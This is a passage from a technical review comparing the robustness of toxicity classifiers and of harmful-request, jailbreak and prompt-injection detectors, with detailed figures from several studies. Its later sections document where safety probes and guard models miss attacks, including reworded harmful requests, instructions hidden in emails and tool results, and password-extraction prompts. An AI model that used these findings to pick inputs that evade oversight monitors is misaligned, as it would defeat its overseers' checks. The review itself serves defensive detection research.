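The methods differed by up to 19.4 points before refitting and by at most 3.3 afterwards. Most of the benefit of the specialised methods therefore came from a better last layer, which a developer can get with fewer resources by refitting. Refitting lowered the score of group DRO with early stopping, so it is not worth doing when the last layer is already good.

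With class reweighting, stopping training early gave 78.9%, while training to the end gave 63.4%. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found the same decline in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* and think it comes from overfitting to the rare examples that reweighting repeats. In their experiments, discarding surplus harmless comments avoided the decline, and discarding only some of them while repeating toxic comments less often worked better still. Refitting the readout of the fully trained network in the table brought it back up to 78.5%, so the long training had damaged the readout but left the features usable.

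### Better weights or a different threshold

Refitting a layer can raise worst-group accuracy just by shifting the decision threshold, without making the classifier any better at separating toxic comments from harmless ones. In an invented group of 900 comments that mention one identity, 100 are toxic. At a threshold of 0.5, a classifier catches 56% of the toxic comments and passes 95% of the harmless ones. If the threshold drops to 0.3 and the scores stay the same, it catches 75% and passes 85%. Accuracy on the worse of the two labels rises from 56% to 75%, while average accuracy falls from 91% to 84%.

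Kirichenko and colleagues saw the same pattern on CivilComments, with higher worst-group accuracy and lower average accuracy. Some of the gain is probably a threshold effect. Toxic comments are more common in the balanced data, so the new layer labels more comments toxic, much as it would with a lower threshold. Class reweighting with early stopping did as well as refitting, even though it did not balance the identity groups, which also supports this explanation. A threshold effect is less plausible for Waterbirds, where removing the background was enough to restore accuracy.

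Surana's experiments help separate the two effects. Reweighting the groups during training lowered the scores of comments with mentions relative to the rest. Toxic comments without a mention outscored harmless comments about white people 88.4% of the time, up from 78.0%, while toxic comments about white people outscored harmless comments without a mention 83.0% of the time, down from 94.8%. But the AUC among comments that mention the same identity did not change. For comments about white people, it was 0.763 under ordinary training, far below the overall AUC of 0.940.

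The readout's treatment of mentions was only part of the problem for these comments. The features may capture too little of what makes such comments toxic, or raters may disagree more about them. Surana's test set had only 276 comments about white people, so the figures are imprecise. However, neither group reweighting nor group DRO improved the ranking within any identity group.

Reweighting also made the classifier more confident in some of its mistakes. The share of harmless comments about white people with a predicted toxicity above 0.9 rose from 0.5% under ordinary training to 10.4% after reweighting. A platform that automatically removes comments with very high scores would have removed many more harmless ones, even though the classifier had become fairer by the usual ranking measure.

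### Pretraining and model size

Even if the readout is often at fault, a better backbone might help by making the core feature easier to use. Izmailov and colleagues compared many backbones, but only on images and on MultiNLI, a text task with a similar shortcut. A MultiNLI classifier decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a shortcut for contradiction. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

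| Backbone | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, no pretraining | 26.0% | 45.4% |
| BERT-Base | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| BERT-Large | 70.6% | 76.6% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 80.4% | 82.3% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 81.2% | 84.8% |

Pretraining made the largest difference, and refitting could not make up for its absence. DeBERTa-Base outperformed BERT-Large despite having fewer parameters, so size alone does not explain the ranking. But the two families differ in both architecture and pretraining, so it is unclear from this comparison which mattered more.

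Whether frozen pretrained features suffice depends on how closely the pretraining matches the task. On MultiNLI, a linear layer on BERT-Base reached only 37.4% before the network was fine-tuned and 73.8% after. On Waterbirds, a linear layer reached 88.2% on a network that had never been trained on the task, probably because the pretraining images included many birds.

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, varied the depth and width of networks under ordinary training. They used Waterbirds, two tasks on celebrity photographs and MultiNLI, but not CivilComments. Larger pretrained networks consistently did better on the worst group in Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and no worse on the photographs. Larger networks trained from scratch did no better or worse than small ones.

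This suggests that larger networks helped because they had learned better features in pretraining, since extra capacity did not help without pretraining. When Pham and colleagues widened only the last layer on Waterbirds, worst-group error levelled off at about 50%. Sagawa and colleagues found that large models did harm, but they trained those models with extra weight on rare groups, so the two results do not conflict. LaBonte and colleagues, whose four benchmarks include CivilComments, conclude that larger pretrained models generally help the worst group, but only if the developer balances the classes appropriately.

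*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) compared BERT with RoBERTa, a model of similar design with much more pretraining. RoBERTa was far better at avoiding shortcuts in language inference, but its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was lower, at 55.7% against BERT's 59.0%. Refitting the readout made the two almost equal, at 72.1% and 71.8%. More pretraining does not necessarily weaken an association between identity and toxicity, and on this dataset the data used to fit the readout mattered more than the choice between the two backbones.

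### Refitting without group labels

Refitting requires someone to label which comments mention which groups. Kirichenko and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that nearly all competing methods already use such labels to choose their settings, so a developer who has them might as well train on them. That makes the comparison between methods fair, but it does not help a developer who has no labels or does not know which shortcuts to look for.

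Several methods reduce the need for group labels. AFR refits the last layer on held-out examples, giving more weight to those the original classifier handles badly, but it still uses group labels for tuning. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting*, AFR's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments stayed between 63.3% and 66.2% as the researchers corrupted more of the training labels, while group DRO's fell from 69.0% to 50.1%. Robustness to wrong labels matters for toxicity, where raters often disagree. Fazla and Hashemi's method for selecting training examples works without group labels, but their main result is for Waterbirds.

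Ravuru and Srivastava automate the search for shortcuts with a system called UNMASK. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. UNMASK keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then edits texts to remove each pattern while preserving their meaning. If the edits lower the classifier's predicted probability of the associated label, UNMASK marks the pattern as one the classifier relies on. It then uses the marked patterns to build balanced groups and refits the classifier's last layer on them.

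On CivilComments, UNMASK found ten patterns. Six contained identity words, which together covered all eight standard identities except male and female. Refitting BERT on the resulting groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 91.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues reached a slightly lower worst-group accuracy, 70.1%, using human labels. But Ravuru and Srivastava started with a better classifier, and their gain of 12.9 points was slightly smaller than the 14.5 points Kirichenko and colleagues gained.

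Ravuru and Srivastava also tested whether training more of the network on the balanced groups would help. Fine-tuning all of BERT reached 67.0%, below the 71.8% from refitting its last layer. For RoBERTa, full fine-tuning reached 71.8% and refitting the last layer reached 72.1%. Once the shortcut patterns had been identified, training many more weights brought no benefit on this task.

The same comparison gave a different result for natural language inference, where refitting BERT's last layer lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points and did not make the classifier more robust. A method that trained the whole network alongside a simple model of the shortcuts raised accuracy by 12.6 points on a test designed to expose those shortcuts. BERT's final features apparently did not separate the core signal from the shortcut well enough for a new linear layer to use that signal.

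UNMASK can't fully replace human judgment. It can't find shortcuts that simple rules can't express, such as a writing style. On CivilComments, it also kept a pattern for derogatory language as a shortcut, although derogatory language is much of what makes a comment toxic. Balancing the data against a core feature like this could make the classifier worse at detecting toxicity.

### Translating text before classifying it

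All of these experiments used English text. For other languages, a developer can translate a comment into English and pass the translation to an existing classifier. This changes the classifier's input but not its weights.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025) tested this approach on datasets in 17 languages. It compared the best combination of translator and English classifier with the best classifier that read the original text but had been trained on data from elsewhere. Translation gave the higher AUC in 13 of 16 languages. The comparison favoured translation somewhat, because there were more translator-classifier combinations to choose from. But translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages when the same multilingual classifier was used on the original and translated text.

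Translation helped most in languages with plenty of online text and good translation systems. It was less successful against classifiers trained on data from the same source as the test set, beating them in only three of seven languages. Good labelled data in the right language can therefore help more than a better input.

Translation can also fail because the text is toxic. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose language model, refused to translate some of the comments. Further training on translation data reduced refusals in every language and raised the classifier's AUC in 11 of the 17, mostly those with more online text.

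The researchers also prompted Llama 3.1 to classify toxicity directly. In six of seven languages with little online text, it was less accurate than a much smaller BERT classifier applied to Llama's translations. Only the BERT classifier had been trained on toxicity labels, so the result does not isolate the effect of size. Still, Llama's extra capacity did not make up for its lack of task-specific training in those six languages.

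## Harmful-request detectors: word counts against hidden states

With toxic comments, the data used to fit the readout often mattered more than the choice of backbone. Research on harmful requests allows a sharper comparison because several teams have trained the same kind of classifier on both word counts and a language model's hidden states. These representations should differ most on pairs such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" The two questions share most of their words, so a word-count classifier has little to distinguish them by. A language model computes its hidden state from the whole sentence, so that state could encode what the person wants, though a probe may not use that information.

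### A collapse on unseen datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They passed the last layer's hidden state at each prompt's last token to a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class. Each training set combined one harmful dataset with one harmless dataset. On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was almost always above 98%.

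In the harder test, the probes were trained on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful questions from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested on three other datasets. They passed 79 to 95% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, but caught at most 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 43% of those in AdvBench. Larger language models did not consistently help. With BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training data, probes on Llama-3.1-8B caught 41.7% of the AdvBench prompts, while probes on the 70B version caught 16.7%.

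Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which add up the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent, on single words and on sequences of two or three words. Their accuracy on familiar data was between 84 and 100%, and mostly above 95%. Vocabulary alone nearly separates these datasets, so a probe's high accuracy on them is no evidence that it detects harmful meaning. These results aren't evidence that the probe relies on the same words, either. We also can't tell from them which representation holds up better on new datasets, because they cover only familiar data.

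### Cleaned prompts and paraphrases

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent but keep the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labeled only 8 to 37% of the cleaned prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, accuracy on those from AdvBench rose from 24.4% to 82.7% for Gemma-3-4B and from 20.6% to 96.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

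Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn the phrasing of instructions. They also found that the probes depend on trigger words, flagging 40 to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain alarming words.

The result for cleaned prompts is strong evidence of a shortcut, although the test is hard. Each cleaned prompt is nearly identical to a prompt in the dataset that supplied the harmful training examples. The training data contained no harmless examples with the same sentence frames, so the classifier could fit it without giving weight to the word that changed.

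The paraphrase result is weaker evidence because all the paraphrased prompts were harmless, and these probes label most unfamiliar text harmless, including most of HarmBench and AdvBench. A probe that labels all unfamiliar text harmless would also have recovered. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts would help separate the two explanations.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger effect from removing highly predictive words, with AUC falling from 1.0 to below 0.10. An AUC this far below chance means the probes were ranking harmless prompts above harmful ones. The hidden states still separated the classes, but in the opposite direction from the one the probes had learned. The paper proposes training on pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent, which improved robustness in a pilot study.

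### Changing the classifier and changing the layer

Wang and colleagues also kept Gemma-3-4B's hidden states and replaced the support vector machine with logistic regression or a network with 100 hidden units. All three classifiers reached 99.0% on familiar data and about 23 to 30% on cleaned prompts. The network did better on paraphrased prompts, at 90.2% compared with 82.7% for the support vector machine.

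Extra classifier capacity could not have helped much here. Wang and colleagues used at most 500 prompts from each dataset, while Gemma-3-4B's hidden state has more than 2,000 numbers. With so many features and so few examples, even the linear classifiers could fit the training data without learning a better rule.

In the other check, they kept the support vector machine and took the hidden state from a different layer. The table gives the share of AdvBench prompts caught. The last column is from their main experiment, which changed the harmful training data instead.

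| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer | Last layer, trained on ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 24.0% | 38.4% | 34.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% | 2.3% |

In this experiment, training data mattered more than the layer. Switching the harmful training set changed the result by 22 to 41 points, while changing the layer changed it by about 14 points for Gemma and Qwen and 18 for Llama. No layer caught half of the prompts. The classifier's effect is harder to compare, because Wang and colleagues tested classifiers on cleaned and paraphrased prompts but tested layers on an unseen dataset.

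When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models whether a prompt was malicious, the models answered correctly for 96.5 to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The models can therefore classify these prompts, but the information they need may not be in a usable form at the last token of a prompt that doesn't ask for a judgment. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) supports this reading, since asking the model to classify the input before probing made its hidden states easier to separate across datasets.

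### How much of the collapse comes from the threshold

Each unseen dataset is entirely harmful or entirely harmless, and Wang and colleagues report only accuracy at a fixed threshold. The scores might therefore still have ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, even though the threshold failed to separate them.

Their figures partly rule this out. The Llama-3.1-70B probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged 0.4% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 5.4% of the harmless ones in Dolly. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly. A detector that ranked the prompts well could not do this at any threshold. But little can be inferred about the rest of the ranking from one threshold, and the Llama-3.1-8B probe trained with BeaverTailsEval flagged 41.7% of AdvBench against 14.0% of Dolly, which suggests some useful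 signal.

The narrow training data probably explain the reversals. Alpaca consists largely of commands, while the harmful training prompts are mostly questions. AdvBench and HarmBench also consist mostly of commands, so a classifier that had learned to treat commands as harmless would misclassify those prompts as harmless. One harmful and one harmless dataset can't show how probes behave with more varied training data, so Fomin assembled a benchmark of 18 datasets.

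### The same classifier on words and on hidden states

Tsatsos (2026) compared the two representations more directly in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Each classifier was a logistic regression with the same penalty setting, and its input was either the prompt's text features or the average hidden state over the prompt's last eight tokens. The language models were base models, which have not had chat training.

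The training data came from XSTest, whose 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts use the same alarming words. In each round, Tsatsos held out a group of harmless prompts together with the harmful ones that share its vocabulary. Tsatsos also tested on OR-Bench, using 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are not and 655 toxic ones. The table gives AUCs.

| Features | XSTest, held-out groups | OR-Bench |
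|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.679 | not reported |
| Sequences of 3 to 5 characters | 0.728 | 0.640 |
| Hidden states, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Hidden states, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Hidden states, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| Hidden states, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |

On XSTest, hidden states beat the best text features by 0.15 to 0.20. The same keywords occur in both classes, which suggests that the probes do more than count keywords. On OR-Bench, Qwen2.5-32B kept its full lead of 0.20, while the other three models lost much of theirs, with Llama-3.1-8B's falling to 0.03. When Tsatsos replaced OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts with ordinary instructions, every probe had an AUC of at least 0.944. The probes easily separated toxic requests from everyday ones and had trouble only when the harmless requests also sounded dangerous.

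The thresholds did not transfer either. At the default threshold, an estimated harm probability of one half, the base models' probes caught 59 to 81% of the toxic prompts and flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless but alarming ones. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19 to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. So Wang and colleagues' results probably reflect both poor ranking and a threshold set for other data.

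Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, found a much larger advantage for hidden states. They trained linear probes on four chat models using harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. They then tested the probes, without retraining, on 800 prompts from Aegis 2.0, which supplied both the harmful and the harmless prompts. The probes had AUCs of 0.873 to 0.886, against 0.607 for logistic regression on word counts.

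This training set was about as narrow as Wang and colleagues' sets, so a probe trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset can still rank prompts well. Li and colleagues' test was easier in some respects, because AUC needs no threshold and the harmful and harmless test prompts came from the same source. Their 1,000 training examples contained only 700 distinct requests. The gap may have been so wide because a word-count classifier has no weight for words absent from its training data, whereas a language model has already learned from pretraining which words have similar meanings.

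### Reusing a probe after the language model changes

Tsatsos mainly asked whether a probe trained on a base model still works after further training has changed that model. The two successors to each base model were the developer's chat model and a distilled reasoning model, made by training the base model on text generated by the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

Further training rotated the direction from the average hidden state for harmless prompts to the average for harmful ones by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the unchanged probe's AUC shifted by at most 0.027 on XSTest and 0.053 on OR-Bench, and most of the larger shifts were gains.

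Simple geometry shows why the loss could be small. If the two classes form round clouds of equal spread and the line between their centres turns by an angle θ, a probe with fixed weights keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation, which is 87% for a 30-degree turn. The probes on the distilled models kept 88 to 98%, more than this calculation predicts. A probe's score depends only on movement along its weight vector, so part of the turn probably didn't affect the score. Directions for properties unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts.

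Further training of the model can also improve the features. A new probe on the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, trained on the same XSTest prompts, had an AUC of 0.815 on OR-Bench, compared with 0.702 for the base model's probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC rose from 0.669 to 0.752, but for Qwen2.5-Math-7B it fell slightly. Wang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from chat training, but they measured only accuracy at a fixed threshold.

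### Both changes on the same training data

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) varied both the representation of each request and the classifier applied to it. They trained every classifier on the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, drawn from many sources. The representations were word counts, sentence embeddings from a small general-purpose text model, and hidden states from 15 chat models, taken at the last token of the user's request. The test set contained 2,248 requests, reworded to make harmful ones look more innocent and harmless ones more suspicious.

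On ordinary held-out prompts, every combination had an AUC of at least 0.96. The table shows median results across the 15 models on the reworded prompts. To compare detection rates, Mishra and colleagues set each threshold to match the false-alarm rate of the chat model's own refusals, typically 4.5%.

| Representation | Readout | AUC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | linear | 0.75 | 23.9% |
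| Sentence embeddings | linear | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Sentence embeddings | one hidden layer | 0.811 | 34.9% |
| Hidden states | linear | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Hidden states | one hidden layer | 0.809 | 36.0% |

With a linear classifier, moving from word counts to hidden states raised AUC by about 0.06, and the gain was clear in 14 of the 15 models. Adding a hidden layer to the classifier raised AUC by 0.017 for sentence embeddings and not at all for hidden states, although it increased the share of harmful prompts caught by two to five points. On this test, the choice of features affected AUC more than classifier capacity did. But hidden states had almost no advantage over sentence embeddings, which come from a far smaller model. With 500 examples per class instead of 2,000, the best probe on hidden states had an AUC of 0.77, below the 0.80 of a linear classifier on sentence embeddings.

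Hidden states had a clear advantage in one case, a family of rewordings on which the linear probe's AUC was 0.11 higher than that of the linear classifier on embeddings. The probe was ahead in all 15 models, but it needed the full 2,000 examples per class to achieve this.

When the threshold was set using only alarming but harmless requests, the linear probe caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than the chat models' refusals did at the same false alarm rate. The network on embeddings caught only about three points more than the refusals. But at that threshold the probe also flagged 59% of another group of reworded harmless prompts, while the chat models refused only 4% of them. The training data included many alarming but harmless requests, so the probe had probably learned to discount alarming words without learning to recognise harmless requests in general.

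The method for choosing the readout's weights mattered more than the hidden layer. Latent Guard, an earlier detector, compares a prompt's hidden state at every layer with the average harmful and average harmless state. Even with 2,000 examples per class, its AUC was 0.65, below that of word counts. Using the difference between the two averages at a single layer raised the AUC to 0.741, and learning the weights by logistic regression raised it to 0.806. Both single-layer readouts are linear and have the same number of weights. A weak result for one readout on hidden states therefore does not prove that the features are poor.

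### Features and classifiers on jailbreak prompts

*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) compares classifiers for jailbreak prompts in a similar grid, with three classifiers each trained on word counts and on features from a frozen BERT model. Extra trees and LightGBM are nonlinear classifiers that combine many decision trees. The table gives average AUCs over 30 random splits, with the same types of jailbreak in training and testing.

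| Classifier | Word counts | Frozen BERT features |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.954 | 0.912 |
| Extra trees | 0.986 | 0.904 |
| LightGBM | 0.987 | 0.906 |

Changing the features moved AUC by 0.042 to 0.082, while changing the classifier moved it by at most 0.033. The simpler features, word counts, did better than BERT features. The benefit of a more flexible classifier also depended on the features. Switching from logistic regression to extra trees cut the share of jailbreaks missed from 15.1% to 4.2% with word counts, but raised it from 18.9% to 26.7% with BERT features.

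Fine-tuning all of BERT gave the best result, an AUC of 0.997 with 1.7% of jailbreaks missed, but fine-tuning changes features and capacity together.

Word counts may succeed only on familiar prompts. Hawkins and colleagues enlarged their data by translating prompts into Spanish and back and by replacing words with synonyms. If a random split put versions of the same prompt in both the training and test sets, a word-count classifier could have recognised the test versions by the words they shared with the training versions.

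To simulate new attacks, Hawkins and colleagues removed one type of jailbreak at a time from the training data and tested the fine-tuned BERT on that type. Across five types, its AUC was at least 0.99 and it caught 92 to 100% of the jailbreaks, with the lowest share for the type least like the others. They didn't run this test with word counts or frozen features, so the grid can't show which would work better on a new type.

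The test was also easier than it sounds. A classifier with an accuracy of just over 80% assigned most of the type labels, so some jailbreaks of the removed type probably stayed in the training data. Almost all the prompts, harmful and harmless, came from a single collection, so the jailbreaks used for testing mostly came from the same source as the training data.

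## Prompt-attack detectors tested on datasets they never saw

Harmful requests and jailbreaks come from the user, while in an indirect prompt injection someone else hides instructions in an email, a web page or a tool's output for an AI agent to follow. Fomin collected 18 public datasets to test whether one detector could detect all these attacks, along with attempts to extract a secret password. The datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Two use the same password set-up, so Fomin merged them and held out each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn.

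The main detector is a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's raw hidden state, taken from the final layer at the last token of the user's message.

### How the source gives away the label

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one class, so a detector can label their prompts just by recognising the source. For example, all 10,114 prompts in Mosscap, the password dataset, are malicious, and all 10,000 emails from Enron are harmless.

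Based on Fomin's counts, a classifier using only this shortcut could label an estimated 90% of the prompts correctly and have an AUC of 0.974. This assumes it identifies the source of every prompt and scores the prompt only by the share of that dataset that is malicious.

Fomin's probe had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, not far above that figure. When Fomin held out whole datasets, AUC fell to 0.912. Across the four main backbones (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and two small Qwen-3.5 models), the held-out AUC ranged from 0.829 to 0.920, which was 8.0 to 16.5 points below cross-validation. Even this test was slightly too easy, because about a tenth of the prompts had exact copies in another dataset. All of these were harmless prompts shared between the purely harmless datasets.

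Six datasets come with official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy with and without training examples from the same source.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Same source in training | Source held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
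| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |

The largest drop was for Jayavibhav, a collection with equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. Knowing that a prompt came from this collection doesn't help label it, so single-class datasets can't fully explain the drop. The classifier may also learn differences between harmful and harmless prompts in one collection that may not hold in others.

Templates shared between training and test prompts can also inflate a detector's accuracy. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100.0% accuracy on a random split and 75.5% when three types of attack were left out of training. In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt.

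### A larger readout, sparse features or another backbone

Fomin also varied the readout and the features under the same leave-one-dataset-out test. Weighted accuracy is the accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, averaged over datasets and weighted by their size.

| Backbone and features | Readout | Pooled AUC | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, raw | logistic regression | 0.912 | 81.8% |
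| Llama-3.1-8B, probably raw | network | 0.841 | 80.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, raw | distance to class averages | not reported | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sparse autoencoder | logistic regression | 0.838 | 74.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B, raw | logistic regression | not given here | 68.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B, sparse autoencoder | logistic regression | not given here | 76.2% |

Fomin describes networks on both raw hidden states and sparse autoencoder features, but does not specify in the results table which kind was used. It was probably the one on raw states, because its accuracy on BIPIA, a dataset of injections in emails, tables and code, was 60.1%, while logistic regression scored 63.1% on raw states and 26.1% on sparse features.

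If so, adding capacity and switching to sparse features each lowered pooled AUC on Llama by about seven points. But the network's weighted accuracy was only 1.7 points below logistic regression's. The network was more accurate on 11 of the 17 datasets, tied on two and worse on four. One of the four was LLMail, a set of emails with injected instructions, where it scored 45.8% against logistic regression's 71.4%. Without LLMail, the network would have been slightly more accurate overall.

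Pooled AUC may exaggerate the network's disadvantage because it compares scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. If one classifier gives higher scores overall than another, its harmless prompts can outrank the other's malicious ones, even when each ranks its own test prompts well. Confident mistakes also lower AUC more. Malicious prompts scoring 0.4 and 0.001 are both misses at a threshold of 0.5, but the second also ranks below almost every harmless prompt. The network's disadvantage would therefore be larger in pooled AUC than at a fixed threshold if its scores were more extreme or varied more between rounds.

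The result for sparse features also depends heavily on one dataset. They beat raw states on nine of the 17 datasets but trailed by 7.3 points in weighted accuracy, and BIPIA alone accounts for about 5.3 of those points. Fomin took the sparse features from layer 27 and the raw states from layer 31, but the difference in layers explains little of the gap, since raw states from layer 27 reached 82.3%. On Gemma, sparse features beat raw states by 7.9 points, so neither representation is better in general.

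A larger backbone did not reliably help either. Gemma-3-27B's raw states gave much lower accuracy than those of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.3-70B reached 83.0%, but in that run Fomin used only 299 of LLMail's 9,998 prompts. The 8B model would reach 82.9% with the datasets weighted the same way. The 70B model's probe did better on the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak, at 89.7% against 78.6%, but it caught only 28.7% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in tool results, compared with 98.9% for the 8B model's probe.

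On Llama-3.1-8B's raw states, the three readouts' accuracy ranged from 76.0% to 81.8%. With logistic regression, accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% depending on the layer, and switching to Gemma lowered it to 68.3%. The choice of features therefore affected accuracy more than the choice of readout. But no choice was best for every attack. Reading the final token of the whole prompt instead of the last token of the user's message raised detection on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but lowered it on LLMail from 71% to 29%.

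### Features that depend on one dataset

To look for shortcuts, Fomin examined the classifier that uses sparse features and asked how much each feature's weight changed when a dataset was missing from training. The retention score of feature j is

r_j = min over i of w_j(without dataset i) / w_j(with all datasets).

Here are two invented features.

| Training data | Weight of feature A | Weight of feature B |
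|---|---|---|
| All datasets | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Without Enron | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Without Dolly | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Without Mosscap | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Retention | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Feature B depends almost entirely on Mosscap. Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, and 14 of the 50 most important features (28%) met that definition. Eight of these, including one for Enron's email signatures, were active about equally often on malicious and harmless prompts and mainly indicated the prompt's source. The other six were active more often on malicious prompts but still depended on one dataset for their weight. A cutoff of 0.3 would count 14% of the top features as shortcuts, and a cutoff of 0.7 would count 56%.

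A low score does not prove that a feature is a shortcut. If only one dataset contains password attacks, a feature that responds to requests for a password will lose its weight when that dataset is left out, even though a detector needs the feature to catch those attacks. Six of the 14 features depended on Mosscap, so some of them may be useful features rather than shortcuts.

Fomin trained a logistic regression to identify which of 18 datasets each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time with sparse features and 89.1% with raw states from layer 31, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Both therefore contain plenty of information about a prompt's source. A safety classifier could use this information, but the test does not show that it does.

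Removing the 14 features lowered AUC, averaged over the mixed datasets, only from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore cautions that the identified shortcuts do not explain the drop on unseen datasets. Other features probably carry the same information.

The retention score may still be useful for explaining individual decisions. Fomin multiplied each feature's contribution to a prompt's score by the feature's retention, which ranked features tied to one dataset lower. This changed the 20 most influential features for 98.1% of the prompts tested.

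### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin then tried to make the classifier less dependent on the source. The table shows the change in aggregate performance on held-out datasets. All the tests used Llama-3.1-8B except the last, which used Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change, in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
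| Weight examples by 1/(dataset size) | −1.0 |
| Weight examples by 1/√(dataset size) | −0.5 |
| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless examples | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Set 22 sparse features identified as shortcuts to zero | +0.7 |

Reweighting helped on CivilComments, where both toxic and harmless comments occur with and without identity mentions, but most of Fomin's datasets contain only one class. Reweighting cannot add harmless prompts in the style of Mosscap, for example, so the link between source and label remains.

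The second remedy shows why removing source information can do harm. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the dataset from raw hidden states, took the 16 directions it relied on most, and removed them from every hidden state. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The safety classifier also had 9.2% of its weight in the dataset classifier's 16 directions, compared with 0.4% expected by chance.

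These directions therefore carry some of the signal for harm as well as for the source. Because so many datasets have only one class, any direction that separates malicious prompts from harmless ones also helps to separate the datasets. A developer would need harmful and harmless examples from the same sources to remove one signal without the other.

Training against a dataset classifier had similarly uneven effects. It raised accuracy on BIPIA by 13 points and lowered it on Mosscap by 9, and results varied between random seeds. Setting sparse features to zero on Gemma was the only remedy that helped consistently, but its gain of 0.7 points was small compared with the gap.

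### Guard models and the attacks they were built for

Fomin compared the Llama-3.1-8B probe, tested on held-out datasets, with three alternatives that need no further training. Prompt Guard 2 checks for jailbreaks and injections. Llama Guard 3 checks conversations for harmful content. The third is Llama-3.1-8B itself, prompted to judge whether the prompt is safe. In each pair of columns below, the probe's threshold is set to match the false positive rate of the alternative beside it.

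| | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe | Llama Guard 3 | Probe | Llama as judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts flagged | 0.4% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Harmful requests caught | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% | 85.8% | 67.0% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Indirect injections caught | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% | 7.1% | 64.9% |
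| Tool-result attacks caught | n/a | 24.3% | n/a | 87.9% | 21.5% | 94.5% |
| Password attacks caught | 100.0% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% | 31.8% | 63.4% |

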